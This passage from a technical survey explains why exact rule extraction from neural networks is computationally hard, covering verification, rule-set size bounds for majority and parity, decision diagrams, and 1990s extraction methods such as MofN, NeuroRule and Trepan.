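Counting the input settings that switch a unit on is hard even for a single unit, but only when the weights are large numbers. With small whole-number weights, a program can take the inputs one at a time and tally how many settings reach each sum. The five-input unit with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 switches on when the sum exceeds 9. Its first four inputs have 16 settings, of which four give a sum of 10, two give 14, and the rest give less than 9. With x5 off, six settings therefore switch the unit on. With x5 on, every sum drops by 4, so only the two settings that gave 14 still switch it on.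 The total is eight, found without checking all 32 settings of the five inputs. For 50 inputs with whole-number weights between −100 and 100, there are at most 5,001 different sums to track. For networks, Barceló and colleagues proved that counting stays #P-complete even when the weights are small.

Barceló and colleagues note that all their lower bounds for networks hold even with a small, fixed number of layers. To find any effect of depth, they had to use a finer theory that treats k, the number of inputs one may change, as a small parameter. They showed that the third question in the table is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, given an unproved assumption about the classes in that theory and limits on how many digits a weight may have.

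### Checking rules that already exist

Many extraction methods use heuristics, so their rules may come with no guarantee that they hold. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, asked how hard it is to check such rules afterwards, with safety-critical uses such as autonomous driving and power grids in mind. Thrun had tried to prove rules using validity interval analysis in 1995, and Barceló and colleagues had classified a version of the same question in 2020, but Wurm knew of no earlier attempt at verification.

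Wurm covers a wider range of rules and inputs. For ReLU networks with real-valued inputs, checking is co-NP-complete for rules about the ranges of single inputs, rules about weighted sums of inputs, M-of-N rules, and monotonicity rules. Monotonicity rules require that certain changes to the inputs never take a case out of its class.

Real-valued inputs complicate the translation from a formula, because an input of 0.5 is neither true nor false. Wurm's construction deals with this as follows:

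1. A small group of ReLU units computes a function f that leaves values between 0 and 1 alone, turns anything lower into 0 and turns anything higher into 1.
2. For each input x, the network computes f(2x − 1) for the plain literal and f(1 − 2x) for the negated one. At x = 0.8 these are 0.6 and 0, and at x = 0.5 both are 0. They are never both positive.
3. For each clause, the network adds up the values of its three literals and applies f again.
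4. The output unit adds up the q clause values, subtracts q − 1 and outputs the result, or 0 if it is negative. The output reaches 1 only if every clause value is 1.

The rule to check is "if every input is between 0 and 1, the output is below 1". If some input breaks this rule, each clause has at least one literal with a positive value. Rounding every input to 0 or 1 makes that literal true, so the rounded input satisfies the formula. So the rule holds exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

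To place the problem in co-NP, Wurm also had to show that every incorrect rule has a short proof of its failure. This proof records which ReLU units are active and which of the rule's inequalities hold, because a counterexample made of real numbers is awkward to write down. Once these are fixed, the remaining conditions are linear, and a computer can check in polynomial time whether they have a solution.

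The result for Boolean networks is less informative than it looks, because the difficulty comes from the rule rather than the network. Wurm's proof for ordinary if-then rules puts the formula in the rule's condition and something impossible in its conclusion. Such a rule holds exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, whatever the network does, so it would be just as hard to check against a network that ignores its inputs. The 1990s methods mostly produced conjunctive rules, whose conditions are trivial to satisfy, so for them the difficulty has to come from the network. Barceló and colleagues' result covers that case.

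Wurm also proved a limit on if-then rules that holds regardless of computing time. A finite set of rules, each stating that inputs in one region lead to outputs in another, can fully determine a ReLU network's real-valued output only if that output is constant. Otherwise the output slopes in some region, and one can change the slope slightly without breaking a rule. The limit doesn't apply to a yes-or-no classifier with Boolean features, because listing every input with its output gives an exact rule set.

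### Exact rules can be hard to question too

The clause network can be described exactly by a fairly short list of rules. Each clause gives one rule with three conditions for output 0, and a default at the end gives output 1 in all other cases. For the 100-variable formula, the list has 430 rules plus the default. Each rule is easy to read, but a reader who wants to know whether the network ever outputs 1 still has to solve the 3-SAT problem.

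In *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers*, Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) considered nine questions that a user might ask about a classifier, including how many inputs it accepts, which features are irrelevant to a class, and what a maximally general rule for a given case would be. All nine are NP-hard for Boolean multilayer networks. They are also all NP-hard for DNF formulas, and a set of conjunctive rules for one class is a DNF formula. The same is true for decision lists, which are rules tried in a fixed order.

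Overlaps between rules cause much of the trouble. The three rules of the five-input unit cover four inputs each, twelve in total, but the unit outputs 1 on only eight. Two inputs satisfy all three rules, so the total counts each of them three times instead of once. Correcting for overlaps is easy with three rules, but with several hundred, the number of combinations is astronomical.

In this study, decision trees had polynomial methods for all nine questions. The enumeration questions may have exponentially many answers, but a program can list them with only a polynomial wait between one and the next. The result is consistent with Barceló and colleagues' finding that shortest rules are hard to find for trees, because Audemard and colleagues asked for any maximally general rule, not the shortest. The branches of a tree never overlap, so a program can count the accepted inputs by adding up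 the number that reach each accepting leaf.

Translating a network into exact rules therefore doesn't guarantee that a user can quickly answer questions about the network. Andrews and colleagues' 1995 framework, which according to Zhou was still prevailing in 2004, measured comprehensibility by the number of rules and the number of conditions in each. Neither number measures how hard it is to answer questions about the rules as a whole.

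### Trained networks and approximate rules

All these theorems describe the worst case. The hard networks in the proofs are built from formulas, not trained on data. A network trained on real data may have a few dominant features and many irrelevant ones, which could let a search finish quickly. Barceló and colleagues list the focus on the worst case among the limitations of their work, and suggest looking for properties that describe more precisely how hard a class of models is to interpret in practice. The theorems rule out a guarantee for all networks, but leave open whether trained networks are easy and how often a given method will fail.

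Experience with satisfiability problems is somewhat encouraging. 3-SAT has been a standard example of a hard problem for decades, but satisfiability solvers often solve very large practical formulas quickly, although they still fail on some formulas of modest size.

The proofs also depend on the requirement that extraction be exact. Suppose a formula with 50 variables has a single satisfying setting. The network built from it outputs 1 on only one of its 2^50 inputs, so the empty rule set, which always predicts 0, has a fidelity of about 99.9999999999999% over all inputs. An exact extractor has to find that one input, while a user who only wants rules that are nearly always right can ignore it. Ignoring it may be safe in a diagnostic aid, where it may describe a patient who will never exist, but is risky in a system that someone might attack, because it could be the input the attacker is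 looking for.

Fidelity is easy to measure for any network. By a standard statistical bound, 18,445 random inputs are enough to estimate a given rule set's fidelity to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, however many input variables the network has. This margin is absolute. A relative estimate, such as one within 1% of the true number of inputs that give output 1, can be harder to compute because it would be zero exactly when the true number is zero, and so would decide satisfiability. Barceló and colleagues proved that such relative estimates can be computed efficiently for single units but, under standard assumptions, not for networks.

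Finding a good approximate rule set is a learning problem, and Golea also showed that learning rules from data is often NP-hard. Training networks can be hard too. In *Complexity Results on Learning by Neural Nets*, Lin and Vitter showed that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with only one hidden unit and one output unit has weights that reproduce a given set of examples. It follows that finding the smallest network that fits a set of examples is also NP-complete.

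People nevertheless routinely trained networks and learned rules from data in the 1990s. They accepted some errors on the examples, used more hidden units than strictly necessary, and worked with data that nobody had designed to make the problem hard. If NP-hardness made a task hopeless in practice, it would have stopped all of machine learning, including the programs that competed with rule extraction, so it is hard to blame the theorem alone for what happened to the field.

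The results of extraction are harder to check than those of training. A proposed set of weights is easy to test against the examples, so someone whose training run has failed can see the errors and try again. A proposed rule about a network may be wrong on inputs that no one has tried, and checking it on all inputs is co-NP-complete, so bad rules can go unnoticed.

### How much time exact extraction needs

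NP-hardness alone does not rule out a method whose running time falls between polynomial and exponential, such as 2^√n steps. With 10,000 inputs, that method would take 2^100 steps, which is still far too many but much fewer than the 2^10000 steps of a method that takes 2^n.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis filled this gap. Under the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables and δ is a fixed constant above zero. The reduction produces a network with exactly as many inputs as the formula has variables, so an exact extractor that beat this bound on these networks would also beat it for 3-SAT. Until October 2026, anyone who accepted the hypothesis therefore had grounds for saying that exact extraction takes exponential time in the number of inputs, even when the answer is short.

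Most researchers found the hypothesis plausible because nobody had done much better. Beame (2024), in *ETH, SETH and Fine-Grained Complexity, Lifting*, wrote that after more than 50 years of effort the best algorithms for satisfiability were still exponential and barely improved on brute force. The improvement for 3-SAT was larger than this suggests. In August 2026 the open-problem web page *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)* gave the record as about 1.307^n steps. Ignoring smaller factors, that is roughly 650,000 steps for 50 variables, compared with 1.1 × 10^15 for trying every setting. For 200 variables it is about 10^23 steps.

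The hypothesis is false. Like the OpenAI refutation described earlier, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) disproves it. An internal Claude model discovered the result, which has been formalized in the proof checker Lean. The notation 2^o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than n, so for large enough formulas the number of steps falls below 2^(n/10), 2^(n/100) and so on. The algorithm uses no randomness. It also counts the satisfying settings, which is a stronger result than deciding whether one exists.

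Every lower bound that relied on the hypothesis, including the exponential bound for exact extraction, has therefore lost its basis. Szeider stated this consequence on the condition that OpenAI's proof is correct. The NP-hardness proof never used the hypothesis, so exact extraction still has no polynomial method unless P = NP, which remains an open question. However, the usual reason for expecting exact extraction to take fully exponential time is gone.

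The new algorithms don't give a subexponential method for networks in general, because the number of variables they must handle depends on the size of the network, not just its number of inputs. A network made from a 3-SAT formula outputs 1 on some input exactly when the formula is satisfiable, and n is both the number of inputs and the number of variables. An ordinary network has to be turned into a formula first, usually by introducing a new variable for each intermediate step of the arithmetic. A network with 50 inputs and 20 hidden units has 1,000 weights in its first layer alone, so the formula would have thousands of variables. An algorithm that is subexponential in several thousand variables may well take longer than trying all 2^50 inputs.

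Exact extraction can be feasible when a network has few inputs or few hidden units. A network with 20 Boolean inputs has 1,048,576 possible inputs, and a computer can run through them all however many hidden units there are. If the inputs are continuous and there are only ten ReLU units, these have at most 1,024 patterns of active and inactive units. Each pattern leaves a linear problem of the kind in Wurm's proof, so a program can check a rule exactly by solving at most 1,024 of them. This method fails with Boolean inputs because the linear problem may have a solution in which an input is 0.5. The clause-by-clause construction needs both the inputs and the hidden units to increase without limit, so it does not show that extraction is hard for networks that are small in either respect. But the problem can still be hard with few hidden units. With Boolean inputs and large enough weights, two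 hidden threshold units can encode the problem of whether some of the numbers in a list add up exactly to a given target, which is also NP-complete.

A pedagogical method, which uses only the network's answers, faces an exponential lower bound that depends on no conjecture and would hold even if P equalled NP. The bound follows from the fact that a single threshold unit can respond to just one input. A unit with weights 1, −1 and 1 and a bias of −1.5 is on only when x1 and x3 are on and x2 is off, and the same pattern works for any number of inputs. Suppose a method has queried a 50-input network on every input but one and received 0 each time. The network may always output 0, or it may be a unit that responds only to the remaining input, so the method has to make all 2^50 queries to be certain. A method that can read the unit's weights can tell whether it ever responds from one sum, the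 bias plus the positive weights.

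## How long an exact rule set has to be

A method that reads the weights avoids the exponential number of queries, but it still has to output its rules, and for some networks every exact set of conjunctive rules is very large. The proof takes a few lines, uses only a single threshold unit, and does not assume that P differs from NP.

### One rule for every smallest majority

Take a unit with an odd number n of inputs, every weight equal to 1 and a bias of −n/2. It outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are on, which means at least m = (n + 1)/2 of them. The 20-input unit described earlier was similar, and its maximally general rules were easy to count. That count didn't settle whether some other exact set, perhaps one with negated conditions, could be shorter. None can:

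1. Consider a case with exactly m inputs on. The unit outputs 1, so some rule in the set must cover this case.
2. Suppose the rule does not mention one of those m inputs. Switching that input off leaves the rule satisfied, but now only m − 1 inputs are on and the unit outputs 0. The rule would be invalid.
3. So the rule requires all m of those inputs to be on. Any other case with exactly m inputs on lacks at least one of them, so this rule does not cover it.

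Every choice of m inputs out of n therefore needs a rule of its own, which makes C(n,m) rules.

| Inputs | Rules needed | Time to read them at one a second |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 462 | 8 minutes |
| 21 | 352,716 | 4 days |
| 101 | about 2 × 10^29 | about 6 × 10^21 years |

Writing rules for output 0 instead doesn't shorten the list, because the unit outputs 0 when at least m inputs are off, which takes just as many rules. A decision tree also needs at least C(n,m) accepting leaves, because the path to each one is a conjunctive rule.

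Blais and Tan (2013), in *Approximating Boolean functions with depth-2 circuits*, credit this bound to a 1954 theorem by Quine. They also say that majority is the worst case among monotone functions, whose output never switches off when an input is switched on.

### What other rules can express

A single M-of-N rule, "at least 51 of the 101 inputs are on", replaces the whole list. Craven thought M-of-N rule sets were often much more concise and comprehensible than conjunctive ones. But *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (Odense and d'Avila Garcez, 2020) scores an M-of-N rule by the number of conditions in the equivalent DNF, M × C(N,M). On that measure a 3-of-4 rule scores 12, a 5-of-13 rule scores 6,435, and majority has the highest score possible for its number of inputs. The measure is useful for comparing different kinds of rule, but it overstates the work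 for a reader, who can check the majority rule by counting to 51.

M-of-N rules don't shorten the rule set for parity, the function that outputs 1 when an odd number of inputs are on. Flipping any input changes the answer, so a valid conjunctive rule must mention all n inputs and covers only one case. Half of the 2^n cases have an odd number of inputs on, so an exact set needs 2^(n−1) conjunctive rules, or 524,288 for 20 inputs. No Boolean function needs more, according to a 1961 theorem by Lupanov that Blais and Tan cite. A valid M-of-N rule must also stop firing when any single input flips, so it has to list all n inputs and require every condition to hold, which makes it a conjunctive rule.

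A small network can compute the parity of n inputs with n hidden units. Hidden unit k has a weight of 1 from every input and a bias of 0.5 − k, so it is on when at least k inputs are on. The output unit has weights 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, and a bias of −0.5. With three inputs on, the first three hidden units are on and the output sum is 1 − 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the output unit is on. Turning on a fourth input lowers the sum to −0.5, which turns the output unit off. For 20 inputs, the network has 20 hidden units and 420 weights.

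### Rules that name hidden units

The parity network can be described in 30 rules if the rules may mention its hidden units. Twenty M-of-N rules define h1 to h20, where h3, for example, means "at least three inputs are on". Ten more rules give the output: "if h1 and not h2, then the output is 1", "if h3 and not h4, then the output is 1", and so on. Replacing the hidden units with conditions on the inputs, as a decompositional method does when it combines its rules, expands these 30 rules back to 524,288.

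Intermediate terms also shorten the rule set if every rule has to be conjunctive. Let p2 mean "exactly one of x1 and x2 is on", let p3 mean "exactly one of p2 and x3 is on", and so on up to p20. Each of these 19 terms takes two rules with two conditions each, so 38 rules compute the parity of 20 inputs.

These terms are easy to follow because each has a simple meaning. The hidden units of a trained network often have no simple meaning, so a reader may get 40 definitions that match no recognizable feature. Craven also observed that rule sets written unit by unit tend to grow with the network, even when the larger network computes a function that is no more complicated.

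### How much a few mistakes save

Majority needs far fewer rules if the rules may sometimes be wrong. O'Donnell and Wimmer (2007), in *Approximation by DNF*, proved that 2^(c√n) conjunctive rules are enough for any fixed error rate below one half, where c is a constant that can depend on the error rate. They also showed that this is the best possible, apart from the value of c.

Short rules chosen at random show roughly why this works. Suppose each rule requires ten randomly chosen inputs out of 101 to be on. A case with 55 inputs on is about nine times as likely to satisfy such a rule as a case with 45 on. With the right number of rules, most cases above the halfway mark therefore satisfy at least one rule, and most cases below it satisfy none. Longer rules separate the two groups better, but fewer cases satisfy each one, so the set needs many more of them.

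| Conditions in each rule, n = 101 | Number of rules | Expected fidelity over all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 10, chosen at random | about 1,200 | 74% |
| 20, chosen at random | about 7.5 million | 86% |
| 30, chosen at random | about 400 billion | 92% |
| 51, every combination | about 2 × 10^29 | 100% |

A more careful selection might need fewer rules than these. The fidelity figures weight all 2^101 inputs equally, and most of the errors occur near a tie. Fidelity on real cases could be higher or lower, depending on how many of those cases are near a tie.

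The saving depends on accepting invalid rules, since a rule with ten conditions also fires when only those ten inputs are on. Methods that keep only valid rules, such as Thrun's, cannot achieve it. For 101 inputs, a valid rule has at least 51 conditions, so it covers at most 2^50 of the 2^100 cases that the unit accepts. A set of valid rules with 90% fidelity must cover at least 80% of the accepted cases, which takes at least 9 × 10^14 rules. In *On DNF approximators for monotone Boolean functions*, Blais, Håstad and colleagues proved a stronger bound for large n. Reaching 90% fidelity to majority takes at least 2^(n − O(√n × log n)) valid rules, so the exponent is only slightly below n.

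Blais and colleagues also found that negated conditions can be useful in approximate rule sets for monotone functions. They are never useful in exact ones, because deleting a negated condition from a valid rule leaves the rule valid. For example, take a function of ten x-inputs and 50 y-inputs that outputs 1 when at least one of each is on. Its exact rule set has 500 rules, one for each pair of an x-input and a y-input. An approximate set with 50 rules of the form "x1 and yj" and nine of the form "not x1 and xi" is wrong on only 511 of the 2^60 input combinations. Blais and colleagues proved that, for large versions of this function, equally accurate sets without negation need a number of rules that grows with the square of the number of inputs, rather than in proportion to it. Leaving out negated conditions to speed up a search can therefore make an approximate rule set longer.

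Parity gains less from tolerating mistakes. One approximation splits 20 inputs into two halves and outputs 1 if either half has an odd number of inputs on. It takes 512 rules for each half, 1,024 in total, and is wrong only when both halves are odd, which is a quarter of the time. Blais and Tan showed that 2^((1−2ε)n) rules are enough to approximate parity on n inputs with an error rate of ε, and that this is close to the best possible. At 10% error, their construction takes 65,536 rules for 20 inputs.

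### Decision diagrams

A decision diagram is like a decision tree, with one input tested at each node, except that separate branches can lead to the same later node. For majority, the diagram only has to track how many inputs so far are on and how many are off. If it tests the inputs in a fixed order, it needs one node for each pair of counts below m, the number of inputs that makes a majority, which gives m² nodes. That is 121 nodes for 21 inputs and 2,601 for 101. Parity of 20 inputs takes 39 nodes, since the diagram only has to track whether the number of on inputs so far is odd or even.

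With unequal weights, the diagram has to keep track of a running sum, and different combinations of inputs may give different sums. In *On the size of ordered binary decision diagrams representing threshold functions*, Hosaka, Takenaga and Yajima proved that a threshold unit with n inputs never needs more than on the order of 2^(n/2) nodes, and that some units need about that many if the order of the inputs is fixed in advance. For 50 inputs, 2^(n/2) is about 34 million, compared with up to 1.3 × 10^14 conjunctive rules.

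Diagrams can be much smaller when the weights are small whole numbers, because fewer different sums can occur. In *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020) give a bound proportional to nW, where W is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. They also tested the effect of precision on single units trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones in images of 256 black-and-white pixels. The units were about 97.8% accurate with weights cut to one digit and 98.6% with two. The diagrams grew exponentially with the number of digits, mostly because of digits that hardly improved accuracy, and at five digits all ten attempts ran out of memory.

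*Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* (Tang, Hatano and Takimoto, 2023) relates a diagram's size to the unit's margin ρ. The margin is the smallest distance between the weighted sum and the threshold, relative to the total size of the weights. The paper's diagrams, which test the same input at every node of a layer, have a size on the order of (n²/ρ⁴) × ln(1/ρ), so a unit that never comes close to its threshold has a small diagram. However, the guarantee requires running the algorithm on all 2^n input combinations, so a short description can still take exponential time to find.

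A diagram with thousands of nodes is hardly easier to read than a long list of rules. But a program can count the inputs a diagram accepts in time proportional to the diagram's size, while counting them is hard for a set of overlapping conjunctive rules.

### Shorter formulas for some units

Liu, Melkman and Akutsu (2020), in *Extracting Boolean and Probabilistic Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, developed an algorithm that looks for units with a compact formula. Like Sethi and Yoo's search, it starts by making all the weights positive and sorting them. It then proceeds as follows:

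- If the largest weight alone reaches the threshold, the formula is "x1, or" followed by a formula for the other inputs. If the other inputs cannot reach the threshold without x1, the formula is "x1, and" followed by a formula for the rest. The algorithm repeats this step for as long as one of the two conditions holds.
- If this fails, it tests whether the unit is a k-of-n rule. That is the case when the k smallest weights together reach the threshold and the k − 1 largest do not.
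- If neither test succeeds, it splits the problem into the cases with and without x1 and starts again on each.

For the five-input unit from Craven's thesis, the algorithm finds that the unit cannot switch on without x1 and that the remaining weights form a 2-of-3 rule, so it returns "x1, and at least 2 of {x2, x3, not x5}", the short form given earlier. In another example, it returns "at least 2 of 5", while an older method by Tsukimoto lists ten conjunctions.

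A single input with a small weight can make the extracted formula much longer than necessary. For example, a unit with weights 12, 11, 11, 10, 10, 10 and 1 and a threshold of 29 is on exactly when at least three of its first six inputs are on. The seventh input never matters, but its small weight makes the k-of-n test fail, so the algorithm produces a nested formula several lines long. Liu and colleagues suggest also trying splits on the smallest weight, which can take much longer. In the worst case their formulas are still exponentially long, which they regard as inevitable for exact Boolean rules.

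Most threshold functions have no compact formula of the first kind, which is built by adding one input at a time. Liu and colleagues give an upper bound of n! × 5^n on the number of n-input functions with such a formula, and a lower bound of 2^(n(n−1)/2) on the number of n-input threshold functions. For 50 inputs, these bounds are about 10^99 and 10^368. But trained units are not a random sample of threshold functions, so the bounds give little evidence about how often trained units have short formulas.

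### Functions that trained networks compute

Majority and parity show that exact rule sets can be too long to write out, but the proofs don't show whether networks trained on real data compute functions like these. A unit with many inputs of similar weight may well resemble majority, while a unit dominated by a few inputs can have short rules.

Liu and colleagues obtained short rules from networks trained on the 1984 voting records of members of the US Congress. Their rule classifies a member as a Democrat if the member voted against freezing physicians' fees or voted a particular way on three other issues, and it was correct for 98.3% of the members. But they had limited the rules to three conditions and measured accuracy on the data, so the result does not establish that the networks have short exact descriptions. For networks trained to recognize edible mushrooms, rule length also depended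 on when training stopped. The algorithm returned the same four-condition rule as the training loss fell from 0.0228 to 0.00258, but it returned more than 20 conditions at a loss of 0.00086.

Shi and colleagues obtained exact descriptions of whole trained networks, using a more general kind of decision diagram. The networks distinguished pairs of handwritten digits in 256-pixel images. For one image of a zero, three white pixels guaranteed the answer, whatever the other 253 pixels were. A majority unit with 256 inputs has no valid rule with fewer than 128 conditions, so this network was far from computing majority. The networks were small, however, and their first layer processed only three-by-three-pixel patches. Diagram size also varied between training runs on the same task. Two networks trained from different random starting points to tell ones from twos were 98.2% and 96.9% accurate,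 but their diagrams had 1,298 and 203 nodes respectively.

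## Methods designed to avoid the search

A subset search is slow because it treats each connection into a unit as different. This is unnecessary for the 20-input unit with equal weights, where only the number of active inputs matters. Trained weights are rarely exactly equal, but some are close, and several researchers in the 1990s exploited this. Others removed most of the connections before searching, or ignored the weights and learned rules from the network's outputs.

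### Grouping similar weights

The MofN algorithm, by Towell and Shavlik, averages the weights within groups of similar weights and then checks only how many conditions in each group hold. One of their examples is a unit with seven connections that switches on only if its weighted sum exceeds 11.

1. **Cluster.** Each weight starts as its own group. The program keeps merging the two closest groups until no two are within 0.25 of each other. Here it ends with a group of four and a group of three.
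2. **Average.** Every weight takes the average of its group, which is 1.1 for the four and 6.1 for the three.
3. **Eliminate.** The program drops any group that cannot affect whether the unit is on. The four small weights add at most 4.4. With one large input on, the sum is at most 10.5, and with two it is at least 12.2, so the small group never matters.
4. **Re-optimise the biases.** The earlier steps may have shifted the point at which a unit switches on, so the program freezes the weights and retrains the biases. This unit doesn't need it.
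5. **Extract.** The program writes the unit as a weighted rule. It is on if 6.1 times the number of true conditions exceeds 11.
6. **Simplify.** One true condition gives 6.1 and two give 12.2, so the rule becomes "at least 2 of the 3".

A unit can keep more than one group. In another of their examples, A holds if 5.1 times the number of true conditions in {B, C, D, E}, plus 3.5 times the number in {X, Y, Z}, exceeds 10. Step 6 turns this into three rules: "2 of {B, C, D, E}", "1 of {B, C, D, E} and 2 of {X, Y, Z}", and "X, Y, Z". Expressing the same unit in purely conjunctive rules would take 19 of them. The program keeps the weighted sum if simplifying it would take more than five rules.

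With 50 connections in five groups of ten, there are 11^5 = 161,051 combinations of counts, compared with 1.1 × 10^15 subsets. Towell and Shavlik describe the running time as approximately cubic in the number of connections to each unit. They could not analyse it precisely because step 4 uses backpropagation, but that step adjusts only the biases, usually in a network with less than a tenth of its original connections. The reduction depends on having few groups. If no two weights are close, each connection forms its own group and the number of combinations is again 1.1 × 10^15.

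Averaging can also change what a unit computes. Suppose a unit has weights of 6.0, 6.1 and 6.2 and a threshold of 12.15. The two smaller weights sum to 12.1, which is below the threshold, but the other two pairs exceed it. After averaging, every pair sums to 12.2, so no choice of bias can separate them. Step 3 is a further source of error because it also drops groups that never made a difference on the training examples but might on other inputs. Towell and Shavlik conceded that only copying a unit and its connections would limit the kinds of error the rules could make.

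MofN was also designed for an unusual kind of network, which Towell and Shavlik built with a program called KBANN. The program converts specialists' rules into a starting network. Connections that correspond to a rule begin with weights of about 4 or −4 and the rest begin near zero, so the weights start in clusters, and they tend to stay fairly clustered during training. The hidden units also tend to keep their original meanings, so the extracted rules can use the specialists' names for them.

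An ordinary network has neither advantage. According to Craven, Towell found in 1991 that MofN did not produce small, accurate rule sets from such networks. To address this, Craven added a penalty during training that pulls each unit's weights towards five centres, whose positions are learned at the same time. Blasig went further in 1994 and pushed all weights towards −6, 0 or 6 and all biases towards odd multiples of 3. A unit with three weights of 6 and a bias of −9 can be read directly as "at least 2 of 3". Both methods require control over training, so they don't help someone who wants to understand an existing network.

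### Matching a unit to a template

In *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction* (1995), Alexander and Mozer started instead with the possible M-of-N rules and looked for the one whose weights would be most like the unit's.

The inputs are −1 for false and 1 for true. The template for an M-of-N rule has a weight of p for each plain condition, −p for each negated one and 0 for every other input, with a bias of (1 + N − 2M) × p. A formula gives the value of p that brings the template closest to the unit's actual weights and bias. The program calculates p for each template and picks the nearest template.

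A unit with n inputs has 2n × 3^(n−1) possible M-of-N rules, but nearly all can be ignored. For a given N, the best template always uses the N largest weights, with their actual signs. That leaves at most one template for each pair of M and N. The sign of the unit's bias excludes nearly half of those, so on the order of n² remain.

| Inputs to the unit | Possible M-of-N rules | Templates needed | Templates if nested rules are included |
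|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 393,660 | 30 | 150 |
| 20 | more than 46 billion | 110 | 1,250 |

A nested rule adds conditions to an M-of-N rule. For example, the short form for Craven's five-input unit is "x1, and at least 2 of {x2, x3, not x5}". Including nested rules raises the number of templates to the order of n³.

The shortcut can miss a more accurate rule, as it does for the same unit, because similar weights do not guarantee similar behaviour. When rewritten for inputs of −1 and 1, the unit has weights 3, 2, 2, 0 and −2 and a bias of −4. The nearest of the nine simple templates is the one for "x1, x2, x3 and not x5", at a squared distance of 3.08. This rule agrees with the unit on 26 of the 32 inputs. The rule "at least 3 of {x1, x2, x3, not x5}" agrees on 30, but its template is slightly farther away, at 3.2.

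Alexander and Mozer expected MofN to be more accurate than their own method, but much slower and more dependent on a fixed set of training examples. They also doubted that its rules were always readable. One rule that MofN extracted for recognizing a site on DNA was a sum of seven counts, with weights between −3.1 and 5.0. Their templates always yield a purely symbolic rule, but they need units that are almost fully on or off.

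### Pruning before searching

A search that is exponential in the number of connections is still feasible if only a few connections are left. *NeuroRule* (Lu, Setiono and Liu, 1995) relies on this to find rules in databases. In its main example, a formula involving age and salary assigns 1,000 artificial records to group A or group B. Nine attributes, coded as 86 binary inputs plus one for the bias, feed four hidden units, which feed two outputs. This network has 356 connections, though the paper gives 386.

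Training includes a penalty that shrinks unnecessary weights. The program then deletes the connections that matter least, retrains, and repeats this as long as accuracy stays above 90%. In the example, 17 connections remained, linking seven inputs to three hidden units and the hidden units to the outputs.

The hidden units can still take any value between −1 and 1, so the program groups the values that occur on the training data and replaces each with its group's average. If accuracy drops too far, it uses narrower groups. The three hidden units ended up with three, two and three values, which makes 18 combinations. The program lists the network's output for each combination and summarizes the list in rules. It then works out which inputs produce the hidden values in those rules. The hidden units have four, two and five inputs left, so there are at most 16 + 4 + 32 = 52 input patterns to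 consider, compared with about 8 × 10^25 for the 86 original inputs.

Substituting one set of rules into the other gave five rules for group A. One required an impossible combination of age codes, and the other four matched the formula that generated the data.

The number of input patterns still grows exponentially with the number of connections to a hidden unit. A unit with 20 connections left would have over a million patterns, and Lu and colleagues warned that the rules could be lengthy even with seven connections. For such units, they trained another small network to reproduce the hidden unit's grouped values, pruned it, and extracted rules from it, repeating the process if necessary. They needed this for a genetics problem with 60 attributes. They acknowledged that the whole procedure took longer than learning rules directly from the data with a symbolic program.

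The resulting rules describe the pruned network, which may behave differently from the original, so they are of limited use for explaining a particular network already in use.

### Trepan

*Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) presented Trepan, a program that treats extraction as an ordinary learning problem. Trepan submits cases to the network, records the outputs, and grows a decision tree that imitates them, without examining the network's weights.

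An earlier program that Craven co-developed tested whether whole rules were valid. Craven gave this up because such tests are difficult for networks with hidden units, whereas classifying a single case takes one run of the network.

Trepan begins by replacing the labels of the training examples with the network's own answers, right or wrong, and then builds the tree as follows:

1. It starts with a single leaf that predicts the network's most common answer.
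2. It picks the leaf where expansion could improve fidelity most. The score is the share of cases that reach the leaf multiplied by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree.
3. It makes sure that it has enough cases at that leaf, at least 1,000 in Craven and Shavlik's experiments. If too few training examples reach it, the program invents further cases and has the network label them.
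4. It chooses a test that separates the network's answers well, and adds a new leaf for each outcome.
5. It stops when no leaf is worth expanding or the tree has reached the size set by the user.

Suppose that 40% of cases reach leaf A, where the tree agrees with the network 95% of the time, and 10% reach leaf B, where it agrees 70% of the time. The scores are 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 and 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, so Trepan expands B first. Trepan has a usable tree at every stage, whereas ordinary tree programs finish one branch before starting another, so stopping them early could leave a large part of the tree undeveloped.

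Each test in a decision tree divides the examples, so a program that learns from 300 patients may have only a handful left a few levels down, where its choices are little better than guesses. Trepan addresses this common weakness by generating new examples whenever a leaf has fewer than the minimum sample. It draws the value of each feature at random, according to how often that value occurs in the training data, subject to the tests above the leaf. If those tests require x1 and at least one of x2 and x3, every generated example meets both requirements.

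Drawing each feature separately can produce combinations that never occur in reality. The fuller version in Craven's thesis reduces this problem by re-estimating the frequencies from the training examples that reach a particular leaf, if those frequencies differ significantly from the ones higher up the tree. The tree should then be most faithful where real cases are most common.

The tests in the tree can be M-of-N rules. Trepan finds the best test on a single feature and then adds conditions one at a time, either keeping M the same or raising it by one. For example, "2 of {x1, x2}" can become "2 of {x1, x2, x3}" or "3 of {x1, x2, x3}". Trepan doesn't use a feature in two M-of-N tests on the same path, because otherwise inventing a case that reaches a given leaf could require solving a hard satisfiability problem.

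A leaf is final once the sample shows with high confidence that nearly all cases there get the same answer. With Craven and Shavlik's settings, 52 cases that all get the same answer are enough, by the formula in the thesis. They limited each tree to 15 tests. A tree of that size has 31 nodes, so sampling 1,000 cases at each takes about 31,000 queries. One of their networks classified DNA sequences of 57 positions with four possible letters at each, which allows about 2 × 10^34 inputs.

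Craven showed that the time to expand one node grows at most in proportion to m²n³v², where m is the number of cases in the sample, n the number of features and v the largest number of values a feature can have. Going from 50 features to 100 therefore multiplies the bound by eight, while the number of subsets of a unit's inputs grows by a factor of about 10^15. The formula leaves out the size of the tree because Craven treats it as a constant chosen by the user.

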